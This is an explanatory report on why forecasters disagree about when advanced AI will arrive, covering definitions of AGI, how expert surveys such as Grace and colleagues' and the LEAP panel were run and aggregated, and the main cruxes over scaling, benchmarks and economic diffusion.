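# Why experts disagree about the long-term future of AI capabilities, and whether the question can be usefully analysed

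## The question in dispute and the terms needed to discuss it

In late 2026, some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to surpass top human experts at nearly all intellectual work within about a year. Others think it will take decades.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains one of the short forecasts, a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a much later date, with a median of 2050 for a roughly comparable milestone. Some of that gap is disagreement about the world, but some arises because the two groups had different milestones in mind and attached different conditions to them. They also answered half a year apart. The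 panel answered in April and May, and the AI Futures forecasters in November, after new estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at one laboratory.

### Four questions that people run together

People who argue about the future of AI often argue about four questions at once: how far AI capabilities can go, how fast they will get there, how fast they will then spread, and how they will affect society, including jobs, wages and security. "Capability" means what a system can do under test, and "diffusion" means the spread of capabilities through firms, institutions and daily life.

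Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Someone may believe that machines will eventually outdo humans at everything, but not for another century. Someone else may expect capabilities to level off soon, near the standard of a good professional, and still expect upheaval in the labour market.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, describe a case where "how far" and "how fast" were confused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. But Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two men really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk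 today, which the survey data could not settle.

People confuse the speed, spread and effects of AI at least as often. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, firms put it into widely used products and workflows. Later still, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its measurable effects. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

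Nobody knows how long the gaps between the stages will be. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might help speed its own deployment. So adding a standard delay to a forecast of capability does not produce a forecast of impact.

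People in the field call all such forecasts "timelines", which hides the fact that they may be forecasting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists some of these events under the heading "Time Until What?", including the first system with a particular capability, the first impact on the physical world, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events might be weeks or years apart.

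### The accountant who cannot be replaced yet

Accounting illustrates the difference between capability and impact. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can draft a tax return from a W-2, the form on which an American employer reports a worker's wages. A later system could do everything an accountant does, more cheaply and with fewer mistakes, while the law still let only a licensed human sign a company's audited accounts.

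An engineer who tests this system will conclude that AI can do accounting. A labour economist who looks at payrolls will find as many accountants employed as the year before. They agree on the facts, but if they had bet on whether AI would "transform accounting" by that date, each would claim to have won.

If the legislature then drops the licence rule, employment might fall within months even though the system's capabilities haven't changed. Anyone forecasting the impact therefore has to predict how legislators, insurers and clients will act, and an expert in machine learning has no special knowledge of that.

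### What the terms mean

The most common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It loosely means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but each forecaster defines it more precisely in a different way. The table gives the definitions used in the most frequently quoted forecasts, along with a few closely related ones.

| Term | Whose definition | Human standard | Range of work | Other conditions |
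|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | OpenAI's charter | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | "Highly autonomous" |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 standard | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, also called AGI | AI Futures Project | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
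| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than human workers; adoption irrelevant |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than human workers; adoption irrelevant |
| Superintelligence | Common usage | The best humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |

*Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI in full. The definition doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". This vagueness once mattered financially, because the arrival of AGI would have triggered a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. The clause no longer applies. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters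 to "the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as proof that the term had become marketing.

The AI Futures Project uses a much more demanding definition. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Brockman's announcement does not conflict with a forecast of AGI for 2028 that uses this definition.

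The terms HLMI and full automation of labour come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the imaginary accountant's job would count as automatable from the day a machine could do it better and more cheaply, regardless of licensing rules. Respondents put the two milestones nearly seventy years apart, although they look almost equivalent because occupations consist of tasks. An older survey used HLMI for machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than every task.

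Even "superintelligence" is used inconsistently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, applies the word to systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most forecasters would call such systems AGI, or something short of it.

A narrower term, "superhuman AI researcher", is central to recent forecasts. It means an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system might be mediocre at law or medicine, but forecasters care about it because it could build more general successors.

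### Two senses of "long run"

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that researchers who called an issue "long-term" could mean that it involved much more advanced AI, that its effects lay far in the future, that it was speculative, or that it was extreme. They treat the last two as reasons why people pick a topic, so "long-term" can still refer to distance in calendar time or distance from what AI can do at present. One author they cite used both, defining near-term issues by date and long-term issues by how advanced the technology was.

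The time scale of an issue doesn't determine how advanced the AI involved must be. Today's algorithms might entrench an inequality that lasts for fifty years, without any new capability. And a system far more capable than any that exists now might arrive next year.

That last possibility used to seem purely theoretical. A ministry might now commission an assessment of AI and the civil service for 2027 to 2031, and its author might assume that a five-year horizon rules out superhuman machines. On Lifland and colleagues' numbers, however, the chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 is between one in three and two in three. A reader who finds those forecasters wildly overconfident and cuts the figure to 5% must still account for the four years after that. Whatever the right number is, the ministry cannot avoid the question by choosing a short horizon.

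The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, has a horizon of this kind. It looks ahead only to 2030, but it presents four scenarios for that period from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. An analyst who leaves "the long run" out of an assessment needs to specify what period the term covers.

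### Who has to take a position

Governments will soon have to choose between definitions of AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defence act, orders the Pentagon to set up a committee that must analyse the forecast path towards AGI "across multiple time horizons" and report by 31 January 2027. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee will have to choose a definition before it can give a date.

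Other parts of the US government have already acted on some view of AI's future. In September 2026 the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" together with an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Sanders and Casar want to ban such systems and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator is operating. These measures would have little urgency if such systems were fifty years away.

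Economists use capability forecasts to estimate how many jobs AI might displace. Some expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages. Their advice informs decisions on training and education. Sarma and colleagues argue that labour and education policy can be based on observed economic effects, which give more lead time, but that security measures have to be based on capabilities. For example, a system that can break into power grids is a threat even before it has many users.

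AI laboratories decide when to build safeguards and when to hold a model back, and several tie stricter protections to specific dangerous capabilities. Fried recounts that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to do more safety testing after judging that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A forecast gives a laboratory some warning that the next threshold is near.

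Safety researchers have to choose what to work on. A five-year research programme makes sense if superhuman AI researchers are fifteen years away, but very little sense if they arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies are not on track to make such a system reliably follow human intentions, and call for a pause.

Even with a shared forecast, these people would not all make the same decision. An official and a venture capitalist can accept the same probability but weigh the danger against the profit quite differently. Sarma and colleagues also note that in policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations changed dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

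### Probabilities, medians and conditions

A probability forecast is the forecaster's estimate of how likely an event is. Someone who says "20%" is claiming, in effect, that about one in five of the events to which they give that number will happen. A single outcome can't refute them, because they expect some of those events to happen and others not to.

For an event that might come in any year, a forecaster spreads the probability over many dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Treating it as the date when the event will happen ignores most of the forecast. The expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute had a median of 2050, but also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and only a 75% chance by 2065. A planner who worries about early arrival may find 2039 more useful. "Median" also has a second use in survey reports, where the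 "median expert" is the person whose answer falls in the middle when all the answers are put in order.

The median year can also differ from the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, and spreads the rest thinly over later dates. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later had to add a note about this distinction to their widely read scenario, *AI 2027*, because readers had taken the title for a firm prediction. 2027 had been their most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later.

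A conditional forecast holds only if something else is true. The 2050 figure is one of these. The panel first put an 80% chance on AGI existing before 2100, or more exactly on most panel members agreeing by then that it exists. The dates apply only if that happens. Multiplying the two parts gives the overall chance of AGI by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the panel's overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and the date at which it would reach 50% falls in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because multiplying the middle answers to two questions need not give the middle person's combined view.)

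Lifland and colleagues attach a different kind of condition to their forecast. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies did impose such a slowdown and no such system appeared that year, the forecast would not have been tested, because its condition was not met.

Conditions of this kind also make a forecast useful to decision-makers. A minister who hears only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer paired questions, such as how the expected dates would change under different levels of investment, or with and without a diplomatic agreement.

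## How to read surveys of AI experts

Expert opinion on AI usually reaches the public as a single year. For the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023, it was 2047, the year by which HLMI had an even chance of being feasible. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026, it was 2050, for AGI. The closeness of these dates doesn't show that experts barely changed their minds in two and a half years, because different people answered different questions and the analysts combined the answers by different methods.

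Anyone using a number from a survey of AI experts should check who answered, exactly what they were asked, how the analysts combined the answers, and how much the answers varied.

### Who answered

Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research, and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% of the roughly 18,500 people they emailed responded.

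A low response rate distorts a survey's results only if nonrespondents think differently from respondents. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong opinions. The team looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Citation counts had no significant effect on the dates people gave, but region did. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond.

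Only 7.6% of respondents had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. Enthusiasts therefore did not dominate the sample, which reduces the concern about bias, but the answers may also be less well considered. Most respondents were experts on AI research who gave a view on its distant future in a survey that took about 15 minutes.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) with such weaknesses in mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer a new survey every month. They include computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists, because policymakers consult all four. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The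 median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the institute ties part of the pay to accuracy.

The panel still depends on who is willing to join. The institute's lists for the four professions held about 4,000 names, but only 280 had completed a survey when Murphy and colleagues wrote. Among industry staff, 57 out of 1,640 had. Other experts joined on a panellist's recommendation. The institute weights the answers so that the panel resembles the population it set out to sample, but this corrects only for traits it can observe, not for whatever makes a person willing to fill in forecasting surveys month after month.

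Survey results can depend heavily on which group is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic in October, found that 91% of the company's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of US workers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and says the two groups had similar views of AI's present abilities.

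Selection could explain much of this gap. Someone who expects Nobel-level AI within a few years has a strong reason to apply to Anthropic, and someone who thinks the technology is overhyped has a reason not to. Staff who own shares in an AI company also have a financial reason to encourage high expectations, since they gain when other people expect great things of AI.

Experience with AI may matter too. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% reported that it cuts the time for some task by at least three quarters, compared with 59% of the staff. Sacher and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They note that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to agree about how the labour market works but disagree about what AI will be able to do.

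A single survey can't separate these explanations. That would require questioning staff before they join, or following those who leave. LEAP provides some evidence that self-interest isn't the full explanation, because its industry experts gave much the same forecasts as its economists and policy specialists. But the industry experts came from many firms, and so few of the people on the lists took part that they may not resemble the staff of a leading laboratory. Track records haven't settled whom to believe either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

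### Two questions, 69 years apart

Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but the full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The survey software assigned the questions at random, so differences between the people asked can't explain the gap. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years, so the result isn't a one-off.

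Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through a surgeon's work in detail may make automating all labour seem harder than it does in the abstract. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have imagined employers replacing their workers, although they were instructed to ignore adoption.

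The HLMI date has had more publicity than the later one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at twenty works that cited the survey. Seven quoted at least one of the two results. Six of these quoted only HLMI, and one quoted both.

A smaller change of wording also shifted the answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent person's answers to the two questions would match. Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show that people in the first group typically gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while people in the second group typically gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

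After Grace and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the answers, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. They gave the two equal weight because nobody knows which way of asking gives the more accurate forecast. The famous 2047 date is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

### Forecasting what the panel will think

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the eighth wave of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked an unusual question about AGI. Panellists had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

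The human standard in the question was the 90th-percentile professional, and the main text of the institute's post attaches the 2050 date to that standard. Confusingly, a footnote describes a much harder milestone, in which AI beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The institute asks about the panel's future opinion so that it can score the forecasts by counting votes, even though reasonable people may still dispute in 2040 whether AGI has arrived. This makes the results easy to misread, as became apparent after the first wave in 2025. Panellists had read descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress up to the end of 2030, and Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that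 panellists had instead been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030.

A share of votes is not a probability. In an example from a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should someone who is 99% sure.

Even a question about the probability of the panel's verdict would not have revealed what an expert thinks about AI. In titotal's example, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also believes that the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and would wrongly see it 20% of the time when it had not occurred. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

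0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

which is well above her own 23%. At least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted to misreading the question, and titotal concludes that nobody can now tell which question the others thought they were answering.

The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the design, arguing that a whole panel's judgement deserves more trust than any one member's, and denied that the error had much effect on the main findings. titotal accepts that the error concerned one question out of 18, and suggests asking people directly for their own probability as well as for something the institute can score. This would add one line to a survey. The 2026 AGI question asks for a probability, so it avoids confusing votes with probabilities, but its answers still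 mix a person's beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel.

Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with first catching the mistake, also objected to the scenarios. In the "slow" scenario, household robots were making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless described the scenario as a plateau close to current levels. People can reasonably disagree about how ambitious it was, but respondents who expected less had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have led others to expect more.

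### Turning many answers into one

Grace and colleagues collected three probability estimates from each respondent and fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates. For each future year, they then took the mean of all respondents' probabilities. Adamczewski reran the analysis with other methods and found that the method of averaging affected the results, but the type of curve hardly did.

If two forecasters give an event chances of 1% and 10%, their mean is 5.5%. If the first forecaster lowers their answer to 0.1%, the mean barely moves, to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls much further, from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Whether that larger drop is appropriate depends on whether people who give extreme answers know something or are merely overconfident. The geometric mean doesn't work for this survey anyway, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%,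 and a single such answer can determine the whole result.

Adamczewski chose the median, though he had very low confidence that it improves on the mean. He also pooled the HLMI and labour questions with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The same responses can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, and anyone who quotes only one of these has chosen among them for the reader.

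LEAP's dates need a further step, because they are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying each of the experts' conditional figures by the 80% chance of that gives the overall probabilities:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The remaining 40% is split equally between the panel agreeing from 2065 to 2100 and not agreeing by 2100. The overall probability reaches 50% when the probability conditional on agreement by 2100 reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median falls in about 2057 or 2058.

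These results are rough, because the person in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other. Three invented panellists show how far off the multiplication can be:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Second | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Third | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median of the column | 80% | 50% | 27% |

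Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' actual views is 27%. Most of the gap comes from the third panellist, who doubts that AGI will come this century but thinks that if it does, it will come soon. That is a sensible position for someone who believes that current methods will either succeed quickly or fail. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

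### What has moved

The 2023 survey is now a historical document, although a journal published it as late as 2025. Its respondents wrote at the end of the year that brought GPT-4, and the year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance, 2027, is about to begin. It remains useful as one point in a series:

| Even-chance date | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
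| Full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. Grace and colleagues had meanwhile widened the survey from two venues to six, which might have changed the result by itself, but they found that respondents from the two original venues held very similar opinions to the rest.

LEAP avoids that difficulty by surveying the same people repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale measuring how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

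| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected level, 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected level, 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' answers changed most. In 2025 their most common choice for the likeliest outcome was level 7, a "technology of the decade", but by 2026 it was level 8. On average, experts now give a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Individual views were still fairly stable. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

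AI came close to one of the panel's short-range forecasts while the survey was still open. Panellists predicted the longest software task, measured in skilled human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR, which runs the benchmark, added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Benchmark results had already exceeded most panellists' near-term expectations in an earlier wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

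### Uncertainty and disagreement

The panel's figure of 25% by 2039 describes the uncertainty of a typical panellist, who thinks that, if AGI comes this century, there is a one in four chance that it comes by 2039. Readers can easily mistake this to mean that a quarter of the experts expect AGI by then. The figure doesn't show how many panellists hold a different view.

If ten forecasters each give an event a 50% chance, their average is 50%. The average is also 50% if five are certain it will happen and five are certain it won't. In the first case, the forecasters agree that they don't know, and a decision-maker can only wait for more evidence or prepare for both outcomes. In the second, five of them are badly wrong, and it is worth finding out what each side thinks the other has missed.

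Statisticians can measure the two components separately when each forecaster gives a range of outcomes as well as a best guess. If every forecaster counts equally, then

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Across all the questions in LEAP's first three waves that let experts give a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If every expert on the panel had the same average forecast, about half of the variation would remain.

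Respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed widely. When Adamczewski pooled the answers to the questions about automating all tasks and all occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of this happening by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Part of this range comes from the wording, since people had answered different versions of the question. Even so, few respondents seem to have realised how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked a subset how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), only 10% answered "a lot".

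The survey's best-known chart also makes the range of opinion hard to see. The shaded band around its central line shows how precisely the team measured the average, and it is narrow because the sample is large. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski found that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. Answers on the full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so an average of about 50% would describe a view that hardly any respondents held.

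## What the experts disagree about

Two people who give very different dates for AGI may agree about most things and differ on only one or two. A crux is a specific question whose answer would change a person's forecast. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060. To find a crux, they first have to agree on a definition of AGI, which may itself close the gap. Each then names something that would move their date by many years. If the second would move to the 2030s on learning that AI can run a month-long project without help, and the first would move to the 2050s on learning that it can't, they have found a question worth tracking. If only one of them would move, the answer may leave them further apart.

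Sarma and colleagues sort the disputes about AGI into three cruxes. The capability crux is whether today's methods, with more computing power and data, will be enough. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI-level systems would change the economy. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would go on improving once it had reached human level at key tasks. Different answers produce four recognisable positions:

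| Position | Are present methods enough? | Spread through the economy | Progress after human level | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | Rapid | Fast, because AI does the research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, moderate | Only with some targeted inventions | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s |
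| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical | No | Not discussed | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Possibly | Slow | Perhaps fast inside laboratories | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Many experts hold a mixture of these views.

### Are present methods enough?

The case for scaling rests on how predictably language models improve when developers train them with more computing power. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. The error in these predictions falls by a roughly constant fraction each time developers double the computing power. If each doubling cuts the error by 3%, for example, ten doublings cut it by about 26%. Ten doublings require about a thousand times as much computing power, but the amount used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which amounts to ten doublings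 every four or five years.

These "scaling laws" have held over several orders of magnitude, and scaling maximalists see no reason for them to fail at any particular size. Maximalists also think that a system has to learn something general about intelligence to predict so much text so well. Sarma and colleagues treat these as separate claims. A sceptic can accept that prediction error will keep falling and still deny that a system with very low error could do everything a person can.

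Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which made it hard to predict useful abilities from a model's prediction error. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the way researchers score a task can create this impression. For example, if a task has ten steps and earns credit only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step the success rate is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score for the whole task. If this explanation is right, progress is more predictable than it looks, but a model with a low score may also be close to having the ability.

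Training data may run short before computing power does. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text written by humans sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train models on text written by other models, or on problems whose answers a computer can check. That works well in programming and mathematics, but it is less clear what would replace human text in law or history, where no program can check the answer.

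Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that models that generate text one word at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world, no experience through senses and no capacity to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns from observation. It predicts an abstract description of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel, so it can ignore details that don't matter. LeCun disagrees with the scaling maximalists far more about what to build than about when human-level AI will arrive. In 2024 he thought it would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

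The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published an article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, has deeper doubts. He is sceptical that neural networks can reach artificial general intelligence without help from other methods, such as explicit symbolic reasoning.

Some sceptics add that present systems lack the creativity to invent their successors. If so, people will have to make the breakthroughs at their own pace. But if AI can do the inventing, the delay might be short even if LeCun is right about the architecture.

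Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026 counted against predictions of a plateau. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, OpenAI's o1 scored about 8% in an early result, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37% by early 2026. In February 2026, another Google system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be hard to solve by memorisation.

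Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

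A result like this is hard to attribute to memorised text, since nobody had published the answer. It also weakens the claim that present systems can't plan or make conceptual leaps. But it doesn't answer LeCun's point about the senses and the physical world, because a proof needs neither. Those who favour hybrid systems can also point out that a symbolic program checked the proof. "Scaling" now covers tools, step-by-step reasoning and teams of agents as well as larger networks, so each side can credit the next advance to its own approach.

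The crux is easier to settle if it concerns performance rather than methods. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching models that cost $10 billion or more to train. Both sides expect such models to score higher on benchmarks, so higher scores would settle little. Unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps would be more informative tests. If performance on these stalled despite a huge increase in computing power, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. However, nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a model has understood a new problem or skilfully blended old ones.

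### Abilities with low ceilings

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that some important tasks leave little room to do better than skilled people already do. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

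Their reasoning is that chance puts a limit on some kinds of skill. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could obtain, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The best possible forecast is 70%, and over many such elections its average score is

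0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a trained human who forecasts 60% would get an average Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. Even a superintelligence could improve on that by only 0.01. Chess has no such limit, which is why computers could become so much better than human players.

The argument depends on how close people already are to the limit, and it treats the available evidence as fixed. An AI that read every local newspaper in a country might find evidence that no human team would, and so lower the limit. A small advantage can also be worth a lot to someone who uses it thousands of times, such as a trader.

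*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a test for 2030 that would give the same 100 questions to an AI and a team of ten superforecasters. In 2023, the study's participants who worried most about AI gave the AI a 33% chance of beating the team's median forecast, while those who worried least gave it 19%.

A newer study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But people who give money to a cause they approve of aren't acting against their own interest in the relevant sense. The worry is about manipulation, such as talking people out of their savings, and a realistic experiment on that would be unethical. The literal prediction therefore remains untested, but the reasoning behind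 it looks weaker, because the champions and professionals would not have lost so badly if they had already been near the limit of persuasion.

### How much would capable AI change the economy?

The evidence on diffusion so far is consistent with more than one view. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with access to GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's capabilities, but worse work on tasks outside them. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Danish data up to early 2024 showed hardly any effect of AI on the labour market.

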